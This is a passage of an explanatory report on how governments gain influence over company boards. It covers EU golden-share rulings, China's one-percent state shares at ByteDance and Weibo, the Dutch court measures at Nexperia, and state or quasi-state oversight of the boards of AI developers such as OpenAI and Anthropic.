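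Belgium could also appoint two government representatives to each company's board. If they thought a board decision conflicted with the country's energy policy, they could ask the minister to annul it, but they could not annul it themselves.

The court upheld the Belgian system for several connected reasons:

- The companies could make their own decisions without prior approval, and the government had to act if it wanted to oppose one.
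- The government had to meet strict deadlines.
- Its powers concerned strategic assets, especially the energy networks, and particular management decisions about them.
- The minister could intervene only if energy policy objectives were at risk, and had to give formal reasons that a court could review.

France's special share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine lacked these limits. An investor needed the economy minister's approval before its holding passed 10, 20 or 33⅓ percent of the shares or votes. The minister could also oppose the sale of controlling stakes in four listed subsidiaries, including Elf's companies in Gabon and Congo.

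The French decree referred only in general terms to protecting the national interest, so investors could not tell when the minister would refuse approval. The court held that such wide discretion went beyond what was needed to secure oil supplies. The ruling came too late to affect TotalFina's takeover of Elf in 2000.

A list of protected assets was evidently not enough, because France had one and the court still rejected its power over the four subsidiaries. That power also worked by opposition, like the Belgian one. The decisive difference was that the Belgian minister needed a reason connected to energy policy, which a court could check. Deadlines and a narrow subject made the Belgian system more acceptable, but they would not have been enough if the minister could have used the power for any purpose.

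Suppose a Belgian gas company decided to sell its headquarters building. A government representative might dislike the sale because the buyer was a political opponent, but the minister would have no energy policy reason to annul it. If the company instead sold a pipeline terminal that Belgium needed in winter, the minister could explain the risk and defend an annulment in court.

### The BAA ruling

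On 13 May 2003, the court considered the special share that the British government had kept in BAA, the owner of Heathrow and other airports, when it privatised the company in 1987. BAA's articles barred anyone from holding more than 15 percent of the voting shares and required the government's consent for certain decisions, including the disposal of major airports.

Britain argued that these were ordinary rules of company law, since anyone who bought BAA shares accepted the articles, and that the limit applied to British and foreign investors alike. The court rejected both arguments. The rules existed because a minister had used public powers during the privatisation, so the government could not avoid EU law by placing them in a private company's articles. The limit was unlawful even though it applied to all investors equally, because it could still deter those from other countries.

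Britain did not try to show that the BAA share was necessary for public security, so the judgment leaves open whether a government could protect an airport in this way. It does show that a government cannot defend a public power by calling it a shareholder's right. Three years after the judgment, a consortium led by the Spanish company Ferrovial took over BAA.

Britain had a separate argument for its golden shares in BAE and Rolls-Royce, because EU law allows member states to protect essential security interests connected with the production of arms and military equipment. The court never ruled on either share. The argument was probably stronger for BAE, whose business is mainly military, than for Rolls-Royce, which also makes engines for airliners.

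Without that exception, BAE's articles would have fitted the court's test poorly. The limit applies only to foreign investors. Under the articles, the directors can enforce it without giving reasons, and their decisions are "not open to challenge on any ground whatsoever". An English court might still hear a claim that the directors had acted in bad faith, but that is far less protection than the reasoned, reviewable decisions the European court approved in the Belgian case.

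Rolls-Royce's rules came closer to the Belgian approach on one minor matter. If the company wanted to change the definitions in its articles, the government had 20 business days to object that the change harmed its rights, and had to act reasonably and in good faith. If the government did not answer in time, the company could proceed. The government had no such deadline for deciding whether to consent to a sale of the reactor business.

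### What binds Britain now

Britain's obligations under the EU's treaty rules on capital ended with the Brexit transition period on 31 December 2020, and British law removed the rules' remaining domestic effect at the end of 2023. A foreign investor can therefore no longer use the *Elf-Aquitaine* ruling to have a British special share struck down. Britain's trade agreement with the EU contains commitments on investment, but it has security exceptions, and investors generally cannot enforce those commitments in British courts.

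The government has since used golden shares again. In December 2024 it agreed to let EP Group, owned by the Czech businessman Daniel Křetínský, take over Royal Mail's parent company on terms that included a golden share. Under it, Royal Mail needs the government's approval for major changes to its ownership and for moving its headquarters or tax residence abroad.

British courts can still review what ministers do, and a company normally has 28 days to challenge a decision under the 2021 Act. The Act has several features that the European court approved in the Belgian case, such as deadlines and a stated purpose, but it requires advance approval for many deals and does not define national security.

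The investment group LetterOne went to court after the government ordered it to sell Upp, a broadband company in eastern England. Ministers were concerned about LetterOne's links to sanctioned Russian owners. The High Court rejected the challenge in November 2023, giving considerable weight to the government's judgment of the security risk. Investors can therefore challenge such orders in court, but will find it hard to win by arguing that the minister overestimated the risk.

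## ByteDance and Alibaba: one-percent state shares with a board seat

At China's largest internet companies, the state wanted influence over what the public reads and watches, whereas a British special share mostly keeps unwanted buyers out of a company. A Chinese state fund buys about 1 percent of a subsidiary that runs a news or video service, which gives it a seat on the subsidiary's board and usually some power over content. The Chinese term is "special management share", but foreign journalists often call it a golden share.

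### Special management shares

Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief by a company that sells corporate data, traces the idea to 2013, when President Xi Jinping proposed that government funds take small stakes in large media companies, which could then raise private and foreign money without the state losing its influence. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for a stake of at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times (2023). In May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, ordered online news services to adopt the system.

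Von Carnap, a researcher at the University of Trier, points out that nobody has a definitive count of these shares. Chinese corporate records do not label them, so Sayari looks for a holding of about 1 percent, an owner traceable to the state, and a new director with no previous ties to the company. An ordinary state investment could show the same signs, so registry data alone cannot prove that a holding carries special rights.

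### ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary

On 30 April 2021, WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology took a 1 percent stake in Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary of TikTok's parent. Three state bodies own WangTouZhongWen: a CAC-controlled investment fund, the national broadcaster and the investment arm of Beijing's city government (BusinessLive, *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance*, 2021).

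The state paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, for its share, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. This was 1 percent of the subsidiary's registered capital, the amount its owners formally commit to it, which was being raised from 10 million to 200 million yuan. At that price the whole subsidiary would have been worth about $31 million, although it held licences for Douyin, China's biggest short-video app, and for the news app Toutiao. The state evidently bought the share for the rights that came with it rather than for a financial return.

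WangTouZhongWen could nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors, and the seat went to Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official. Wu had headed the CAC division that supervises online commentary and had led study sessions on the party and Xi at companies around China. About ten years earlier he had written on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that he wished to "cut off the dog head" of Chinese people with liberal, Western values.

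The Financial Times saw the subsidiary's charter and bylaws, which gave Wu much more power over content than over business. He had a vote on business strategy, investments, mergers, the distribution of profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives, but the other two directors could outvote him on some issues. He could chair a "content safety committee" or appoint its chair. He could also call a board meeting whenever he wanted.

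The newspaper adds that Wu could appoint the editor-in-chief, who acts as the company's chief censor. But the bylaw it quotes gives him only a veto, by requiring his approval for "appointing or dismissing the editor in chief". The veto over dismissals may matter more, since the managers could not remove an editor who sided with Wu against them unless he agreed.

Suppose Douyin's managers wanted to buy a games studio and to allow more videos about unemployment. Wu might oppose both plans and lose the board vote on the studio by two to one. The plan for the videos might never come to a vote, because Wu could raise his objection with an editor in the committee he chaired, and the editor would know that the managers could not dismiss an editor on their own.

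### What ByteDance says the share covers

ByteDance told Reuters in 2021 that the subsidiary related only to some of its video and information platforms in China and held some of their licences (Euronews, 2021). It later said that the subsidiary had "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations". According to BusinessLive, ByteDance had negotiated for the state to invest in the subsidiary instead of the holding company, which also owns the overseas businesses. In 2022 it renamed the subsidiary Douyin Information Service, dropping "ByteDance" from the name. People with knowledge of the change told the Financial Times that executives wanted to distance Wu from the company's global products. Sayari suspects that they wanted to hide the connection with the state, and both explanations could be true.

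Sayari also repeats *The Wall Street Journal*'s claim that the CAC bought the share because the Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok's American business, and that China wanted to secure TikTok's algorithm. The timing is consistent with this claim, but a state fund had bought a similar share in Weibo in April 2020, four months before Trump's order. The CAC's existing programme for Chinese media explains the ByteDance share at least as well.

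ByteDance's account of the legal structure is plausible, but it shows only that Wu had no formal vote on TikTok. The Chinese government could still pressure ByteDance's staff in China, as US officials feared.

### Weibo, Alibaba and Tencent

| Company | Subsidiary | Date | State shareholder | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Technology | April 2020 | A company under the CAC's investment fund | One of three directors; veto over some content matters and some future financing |
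| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology | April 2021 | A company with three state owners | One of three directors; veto over the editor-in-chief; chair of the content committee |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | 2022 | Beijing Radio and Television Station | A director |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | January 2023 | A company under the CAC's investment fund | A director |
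| Alibaba | Youku Film and Television, Shanghai | By January 2023 | A company under Zhejiang Media Group | A director |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | October 2023 | A company with links to the CAC | Unknown |

The state share at Weibo is the best documented, because Weibo is listed in New York and Hong Kong and must describe the arrangement to investors. Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses. The listed parent is a Cayman Islands company, so it owns no shares in Weimeng, the subsidiary that holds the licences and domain names. Four employees of Weibo or its controlling shareholder own 99 percent of Weimeng on paper. They have signed contracts giving the Weibo group their votes and an option to buy their shares.

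The state's company owns the remaining 1 percent and has signed none of these contracts. Weibo cannot vote those shares, buy them or hold them as security. It still controls Weimeng through the other 99 percent, except where the state has a veto.

The state paid 10.7 million yuan, about $1.5 million, for this position. Weimeng and a sister company, together with their subsidiaries, bring in about 86 percent of Weibo's revenue, which was $1.76 billion in 2025. But the contracts pass nearly all of the economic benefit to the Weibo group as service fees, so a 1 percent share of what is left in Weimeng is probably worth little. As at ByteDance, the stake is valuable to the state because it comes with a board seat and a veto.

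The known state shares at Alibaba are in its media businesses, not in online shopping, its main activity. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content at the video service Youku and the web browser UCWeb. The Guangzhou subsidiary's new director, Zhou Mo, is probably the mid-level CAC official of the same name, though the registry gives only the director's name. Asia Fund Managers reports that the Shanghai subsidiary's director, Jin Jun, was an executive of the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group.

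In January 2023, Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, was pushing for its state shareholder to be a government body from Shenzhen, its home city, instead of the CAC's fund in Beijing. A city government might have cared more about Tencent's jobs and taxes than about its news content. Tencent apparently failed. Sayari reports that a different buyer took the share that October, a company whose officers also appear at the CAC's other holding companies.

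The rights differ by company. Kuaishou said in November 2022 that the Beijing broadcaster had no veto over its business, according to a Reuters report that Sayari cites. The state may therefore have less formal power at Kuaishou than at Weibo, though it holds 1 percent of each.

### What is known of the effects

Nobody can trace a publicly known decision to Wu or another of these directors. This is only weak evidence that they do nothing, because board minutes are private and a company would have no reason to announce that a director had rejected its choice of editor. Even if Douyin removed a video after a call from the CAC, outsiders could not tell whether the CAC had acted as a regulator or through its board seat.

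No published study seems to isolate the effect of these state shares on investment, share prices or censorship. Such a study would be difficult because the state chose companies with large news and video audiences, which it would have watched closely anyway. It also bought several of the shares during or just after a campaign of fines and investigations against the same industry, so a fall in a company's share price could reflect either the purchase or the campaign.

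One argument for these shares concerns the ride-hailing company Didi. The CAC advised Didi to complete a cybersecurity review before listing its shares in New York. Didi went ahead with the listing in June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. The CAC announced an investigation within days, and Didi eventually left the exchange. Oman Observer's *China’s golden tech grab*, an opinion article, suggests that a government director might have vetoed the listing and prevented the trouble that followed.

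Judging by the terms known from other companies, it is doubtful that a state share would have stopped Didi's foreign listing. Didi already knew what the CAC wanted, so a director's warning would have added little. The director would have needed a veto, but the state holds its shares in operating subsidiaries, while a foreign listing normally involves the offshore parent. For example, Weibo's state shareholder can veto some financing of Weimeng, but the annual report mentions no such right over the parent. A government director at Didi might still have persuaded the managers to wait, because they would have known that the director represented the state.

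### New control or a formal version of the old

Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* quotes the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who says the shares at Weibo's parent and ByteDance have let the government appoint a director, veto important decisions and have a "more direct say over content issues". Alex Capri, an analyst quoted by Egypt Independent, goes further, describing them as a way to achieve surveillance and censorship "from the inside out".

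But the state already had several ways to control these companies. Oster and Osawa describe the ByteDance share as part of an effort to supervise online media that began long before the regulatory crackdown. Since 2013, Chinese rules have required internet companies to review cultural content before they publish it. Weimeng also depends on licences that expire, including one for online cultural services that runs until 30 December 2026. A company that depends on such licences has good reason to obey the CAC, with or without a CAC director on its board.

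The Communist Party also has branches, or cells, inside most private companies. According to von Carnap, official figures put the number of cells at 1.6 million by 2023, and experts estimate that nearly every technology company has one. A cell organises party members among the staff but, unlike a director, does not automatically have a vote on the board. Sayari identifies Zhang Fuping as both the secretary of ByteDance's party committee and the company's editor-in-chief, so the job over which Wu had a veto already belonged to a senior party figure.

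This makes the second reading more convincing for censorship. The state could already order ByteDance to remove a video, and it had a party secretary in charge of content. Wu's seat probably gave the state earlier warning of the company's plans and gave a cooperative editor some protection. The seat added more influence over business decisions, because licences and content rules do not normally give a regulator a vote on a merger or on executives' pay. The other two directors could outvote him on some of these matters, though they might hesitate to overrule an official whose former employer licensed and punished their company.

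A company might also hope that a state shareholder would make regulators more helpful. Von Carnap mentions that golden shares can involve access to media and publishing licences. Weibo's experience suggests that such help is not automatic. Six years after the state bought a share in Weimeng, the company was still talking to the authorities about an internet publishing permit.

### AI developers

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also train large AI models, but none of the known state shares is clearly in a subsidiary that trains them, and the published descriptions mention only video, news, a browser and social media. If ByteDance trains its models in another subsidiary, Wu's seat gives him no vote on how much computing power to buy or when to release a model. His power over content might still matter if Douyin used the model to write or recommend posts, because the committee could object to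 what appeared on the app.

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek has a state shareholder on different terms. In June 2026 it closed its first outside funding round, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to Li's *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (2026). Most investors put their money into a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. They have no voting rights and cannot sell for five years. But China's national AI investment fund reportedly invested directly in DeepSeek, has voting rights and can sell at any time. Reuters could not verify these terms, according to stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein*.

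The fund would have too few votes to control any decision. ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* puts the fund's contribution at about 1 billion yuan, which would buy roughly 0.25 percent of the company at the reported valuation, and Liang's control at about 84 percent. The newsletter refers to the fund's "seat" in its introduction but then describes only voting rights. Without a board seat or a veto, the stake is an unusually favourable investment rather than a special management share, though it gives the state formal standing as a shareholder, which Tencent and the other investors lack.

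The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's funding round of nearly $16 billion. DeepSeek is not publicly known to have a government-appointed director.

The same is true of Moonshot AI and StepFun, two other Chinese developers with state investors. JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), which summarises a *Fortune* article, says that investors with government links took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018. It also reports that in April 2026 China began to require strategically important AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment. The government can therefore refuse an American shareholder at any of these companies without owning a share or having a director on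 the board.

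## Nexperia: a court-appointed director with the deciding vote

In the autumn of 2025, a Dutch minister gained a veto over decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia, although the Dutch state owned none of its shares. Within a week, a Dutch court had suspended the company's Chinese chief executive and given a new director the deciding vote on its board. China responded with export controls that stopped car production lines, and Nexperia has since split into a Dutch-led company and a Chinese one.

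### A chipmaker divided between Europe and Asia

Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It grew out of the Dutch electronics group Philips and has its headquarters in Nijmegen. The Chinese company Wingtech acquired it in 2019 (Hennis, *Nexperia*, 2025). Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, ran Nexperia and owned 15 percent of Wingtech. The Chinese state indirectly held another 30 percent.

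Most of Nexperia's silicon wafers come from its factories in Germany and Britain. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, which they package and test. The head of the Chinese unit told Yicai Global that about 70 percent of shipments came from Dongguan in southern China before the dispute (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

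The British government had already made Nexperia give up a factory in Wales because of its Chinese ownership. In late 2023, Nexperia's managers asked the Dutch economics ministry to help the company gain recognition as a Dutch company. Nexperia also promised the state that it would set up a supervisory board with decision-making powers, but did not. Van Gerven (2025) reports in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* that Zhang resisted changes that would have shielded the company from new American export restrictions. On 29 September 2025, the United States announced that its restrictions on listed companies would also cover businesses in which they owned at least half. Wingtech was on the list, so Nexperia came under the same restrictions.

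### The minister's order

The next day Vincent Karremans, the economics minister, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act. This law lets ministers give companies orders to keep essential goods available in an emergency. It dates from 1952, and this was its first use, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

Karremans acted on his own authority, without a request from the company or approval from a court. In a letter to parliament dated 14 October (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), he accused Zhang of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned outside the Nexperia group. In a second letter, dated 19 November (*Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), he added that there were plans to close the European sites or shrink them drastically once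 the transfer had gone far enough.

For up to a year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff without permission, but ordinary production and exports could continue. The minister could have harmful decisions "blocked or reversed", according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

The order worked like a very broad golden share, except that the minister could create it immediately and without a clause in the company's articles. He could stop Nexperia from moving a production line but could not make it build one. Karremans called the state a "supervisor" and rejected reports that it had taken control. He was right that the order did not let him run the company, but his power to block the dismissal of managers gave him considerable influence over the people who did.

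### The Enterprise Chamber's measures

The Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, handles disputes about how companies are run. If it finds valid reasons to doubt a company's management, it can order an investigation and impose temporary measures in the meantime.

On 1 October, three executives asked the court to do both, according to Caixin Global's *Wingtech Chair Vows to Regain Control of Nexperia After 100-Day Standoff* (2026). They filed the petition in the company's name, so Nexperia was formally asking the court to suspend its own chief executive. The state and Nexperia's works council, which represents employees, later joined the case as interested parties.

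The chamber first intervened within hours, without hearing Zhang or Wingtech, which Hennis says it had never done before. After an emergency hearing, it ruled on 7 October that there were valid reasons to doubt Nexperia's management. Its measures were:

- It suspended Zhang as a director.
- It appointed a temporary non-executive director, Guido Dierick, with the deciding vote.
- It placed all but one of the shares under an administrator, the lawyer Arnold Croiset van Uchelen.

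One ground was a conflict of interest. Zhang had told Nexperia to place orders worth about €200 million with a loss-making Chinese company in which he had a controlling interest. According to Hennis's summary of the ruling, Nexperia did not need the products and could not use them. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch Nexperia takeover saga partly driven by CEO misappropriating USD200 million*, which relies on court records in the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, reports instead that Nexperia ordered more than $200 million worth but needed less than $100 million.

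The other ground was how Zhang governed the company. The chamber cited the missing supervisory board and his dismissal of a fellow director and several key managers shortly before the petition.

### How strong the deciding vote is

English-language accounts differ on what Dierick's vote can do. DutchNews.nl (2026) calls it a casting vote, which would normally only break a tie. *Government intervention*, by the Dutch law firm Loyens & Loeff, refers to "decisive voting rights", which suggests that he can prevail even when all the other directors oppose him. If he had only a casting vote on a board of four, the other three could outvote him. The difference has probably mattered little so far, because the executives who remained after Zhang's suspension broadly wanted what the court had ordered.

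Transferring the shares protected those executives, because Wingtech could otherwise have voted to dismiss them. The effect resembles an American proxy agreement, except that the owner never consented. Wingtech holds Nexperia through a Hong Kong company, Yuching Holding, which still owns the shares but has lost its majority of the votes. The court left it control of one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information.

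Judges, not the government, appointed Dierick. They imposed the measures in the interests of Nexperia and its business, so he avoids much of the usual conflict between serving a company and serving a state. The minister's order "plays no role" in a later ruling, according to *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a summary by the Dutch judiciary, Rechtspraak.

Hennis writes that the chamber justified acting without a hearing in October partly on the grounds that the government's order and the American restrictions had put Nexperia's survival at risk. The government had therefore helped create the emergency in which the court appointed Dierick, though it did not choose him.

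### Export controls and stopped production lines

China retaliated on 4 October, eight days before the Dutch order became public, by requiring Nexperia's Chinese sites to obtain a licence for deliveries to customers. Licensing was slow and uncertain, and chips ran short. Honda had to halt production of some cars, and Mercedes-Benz looked for alternative suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Production lines in the European car industry stalled for several weeks.

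On 1 November, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States and China announced an agreement to resume exports. Companies could apply for exemptions from the Chinese controls. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and called China's measures to restore supplies "a show of goodwill" (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Nexperia still had to tell him when it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

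Karremans told parliament that Nexperia no longer showed signs of the conduct that had worried him, and that the court's measures gave him further confidence. He could safely suspend his veto because Zhang remained suspended and Wingtech still could not vote its shares. China therefore won a concession from the minister, but Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. At the end of December, China's commerce ministry was still telling the Dutch government to "immediately correct its mistake", according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*.

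A government can offer in negotiations to withdraw a director it appointed, but Karremans could not do this with Dierick because only the court could remove him. This protected the board from Chinese pressure but made a diplomatic settlement harder.

The retaliation mostly hurt car manufacturers, which had no part in the dispute. The order had left Nexperia free to export, but most of its chips passed through China, which could stop them. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the Volt party accepted the need to intervene but compared the minister to a driver who had pressed the accelerator without updating the navigation system. It asked whether he had foreseen China's reaction, and why parliament had heard nothing until 14 October. These were fair questions, since the order was meant to keep chips available.

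### The split

Chip shipments resumed, but the company remained split. The Chinese unit declared that it would operate independently. Headquarters stopped sending it wafers and said the unit had not paid for them, according to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership invoking China's anti-sanctions law* (2026).

Nexperia accuses the Chinese unit of taking corporate seals and opening unauthorised bank accounts. Chinese companies use seals to validate contracts and other official documents. If Dierick and his colleagues dismissed the manager of the Dongguan plant, but he stayed in the office with the seal and the staff's support, the board would need Chinese officials or a Chinese court to remove him.

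Wingtech's side blames the interim managers. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech May Seek USD8 Billion in Damages Over Nexperia Control Dispute* quotes an insider who said the managers had dismissed senior employees of Chinese heritage, blocked email accounts in China and stopped paying salaries there. Nexperia replies that it never completely stopped shipping wafers and sold some directly to customers. Both accounts of the wafers could be true, because headquarters could bypass its Chinese factory and still supply the customers who bought the chips.

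On 11 February 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation and kept its measures in place. It found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. It also saw indications that Zhang had changed the strategy without internal consultation, restricted the powers of European managers and abandoned agreements with the ministry. These are reasons for doubt, not yet findings of mismanagement. The investigation would also cover the split, which the chamber acknowledged had developed after it intervened. The investigators' report will in principle stay confidential, so the public may never see much of the evidence.

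Supplying wafers gave headquarters some power over Dongguan, but that power did not last. The Chinese unit began looking for wafers elsewhere in late 2025 and had largely rebuilt its supply chain by September 2026. Headquarters is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers.

In October 2026 Nexperia said it had asked for financial data about its own Chinese subsidiaries and received no substantive answer, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). A director's right to see the company's records is of little use if the people who keep them refuse to provide them.

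### Courts in two countries

Each side then turned to the courts of its own country:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| May | Wingtech sues Nexperia entities and managers in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) |
| August | A Chinese court freezes up to 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets until August 2029 |
| 2 November | A Dongguan court forbids the sale of Nexperia shares, intellectual property and other assets, with fines of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) a day |
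| 3 November | Nexperia announces a Dutch lawsuit against Wingtech and Zhang; Wingtech puts the claim at $2 billion |
| 11 November | The Enterprise Chamber orders Wingtech to drop two of its claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business |

The amounts in the Chinese cases come from ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026). The Chinese court's freeze on Nexperia's assets changed little in practice because the company had already lost control of them (van Gerven, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets*, 2026).

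The fines under the Dutch ruling of 11 November could be much larger. Most of the ruling's obligations carry a penalty of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Wingtech's account in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China. If Chinese courts refuse to enforce the fines, Nexperia will have to look for Wingtech's assets elsewhere, and the most valuable one a Dutch court can easily reach may well be Wingtech's stake in Nexperia.

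### What control of the board secured

The measures kept Zhang out of office, protected the European managers he had wanted to dismiss and stopped Wingtech from voting them out. The board could also stop orders to Zhang's other company and look for new manufacturing partners. It kept control of the European factories, which make most of the wafers, but lost the plant that had handled most of the shipments.

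It is harder to know what would have happened without the intervention. Karremans told parliament that Nexperia's wafer production would soon have disappeared from Europe. Zhang's lawyer partly supported this in January 2026, when he disclosed that Nexperia had explored selling its European factories under a plan called Project Rainbow. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) reports that, according to the lawyer, the purpose was to avoid an American blacklist. A buyer might have kept the factories running in Europe, so a sale was a different danger from the removal of their technology to China. The public evidence does not show how close either was to happening.

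### The government's defence and Wingtech's objections

Karremans defended the order as a temporary measure against one company's mismanagement. He said that European governments broadly supported it, that Wingtech could challenge it in court, and that he had acted without instructions from any country. According to the records that *NRC* obtained, the United States had been pressing for Zhang's removal for months, and the order came a day after the new American rule. American policy clearly affected the timing, though neither fact proves that he took instructions.

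Wingtech's first objection is to the court's procedure. In November 2025 it appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court against rulings that it said the chamber had made "in a single day" without hearing its arguments, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*. Hennis also thinks such a ruling may conflict with the right to a fair hearing and, because it transferred shares, with the right to property. The chamber answered that it had to freeze the situation for a few days until it could hold a proper hearing. That is a reasonable defence of the first ruling. The chamber ordered the later measures after hearings at which Wingtech's side could argue its case, including a public one in January 2026.

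Wingtech also objects that the Netherlands is expropriating a Chinese investor. The court replied in February that Yuching still owned the shares and had only temporarily lost its majority of the votes. The loss has been expensive for Wingtech, whose own shares fell by more than 70 percent in the first ten and a half months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

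The objection has become stronger. In November 2026, the court allowed its appointees to ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says the appointees had already proposed that it keep only the Chinese business and accept a minority stake in the rest. They deny trying to expropriate Wingtech and say they are not currently preparing to sell a majority stake or divide the company. But they argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries.

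The court removed Zhang in 2025 over concerns about conflicts of interest. An honest chief executive could end those conflicts without Wingtech giving up ownership. But if the problem is now that other governments distrust a Chinese owner, better management will not solve it, and Wingtech has no obvious way to regain its votes.

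## Government influence on the boards of AI developers up to 2026

As far as the public record shows, no government had appointed a director to an American frontier AI developer by early December 2026. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Former officials had, however, joined two of the boards, two state attorneys general had set conditions on OpenAI's structure, and private bodies held special voting rights that resemble golden shares. A Senate bill would put federal representatives on the boards.

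In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis predicted in *Soft Nationalization* that the US government would gain control over AI developers in steps, through regulation, contracts and other policy tools, rather than take them over outright. The federal measures of 2026 have been gradual, as predicted, but they are mostly voluntary and so far give the government little control.

| Person or body | Who chooses them | What they see | What they can stop |
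|---|---|---|---|
| Former officials on the boards | The company | What any director may see | Nothing alone |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Safety and security processes; the chair also gets the company board's papers | The release of a model |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | State voters | Notice of major changes; California also has regular meetings | Nothing directly, but they can go to court |
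| Anthropic's Class T directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | What any director may see | Any board decision, if they vote together |
| Directors under the Sanders bill (proposed) | A commission whose members the President appoints | What any director may see | Any board decision, if they fill half the seats and vote together |
| Board committees under the White House Accord | The companies | Reports from safety staff and auditors | No stated power |

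### Former officials

In June 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Nakasone, a retired general, had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command until early that year. Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, is a director of Anthropic. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), he and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis are the two members of the board's safety and risk committee.

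Nakasone and Liddell have backgrounds similar to those of many government-approved directors, such as Admiral Mullen at Sprint, but OpenAI and Anthropic needed nobody's approval to appoint them and can replace them with anyone.

Unlike outside directors at foreign-owned defence contractors, the two men also have no agreement requiring them to report to the government. If Nakasone learned at a board meeting that a new model could break into power station control systems, he could press the managers to warn the authorities, but he might breach his duty to the company by passing on confidential details himself.

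A former official on a company's board can still help it understand what foreign spies want and which agency to call. The official's contacts can also help the company influence the government, so these directors are not simply a form of government influence on the boards.

### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit business and proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of that business.

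Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's nonprofit was meant to benefit everyone. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Because OpenAI wanted assurance that neither would object to its restructuring, both could demand conditions, as CFIUS can when a foreign buyer wants approval. They lack this leverage over a developer that no charity owns or controls.

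In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives more detail. The most important for the board are:

- Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
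- On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require safety measures and halt the release of a model, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the directors' regular papers.
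- Within a year, at least one other director of the nonprofit had to stay off the company's board.

The rule on safety decisions removes much of the directors' conflict of loyalties, but it is hard to decide when the rule applies. For example, a decision about how many engineers should monitor a model in training concerns both safety and cost. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security".

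The nonprofit's power comes from its Class N shares, which work like a privately held golden share. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create most new kinds of stock that can vote on directors. The nonprofit's own board decides whether to give up the Class N shares.

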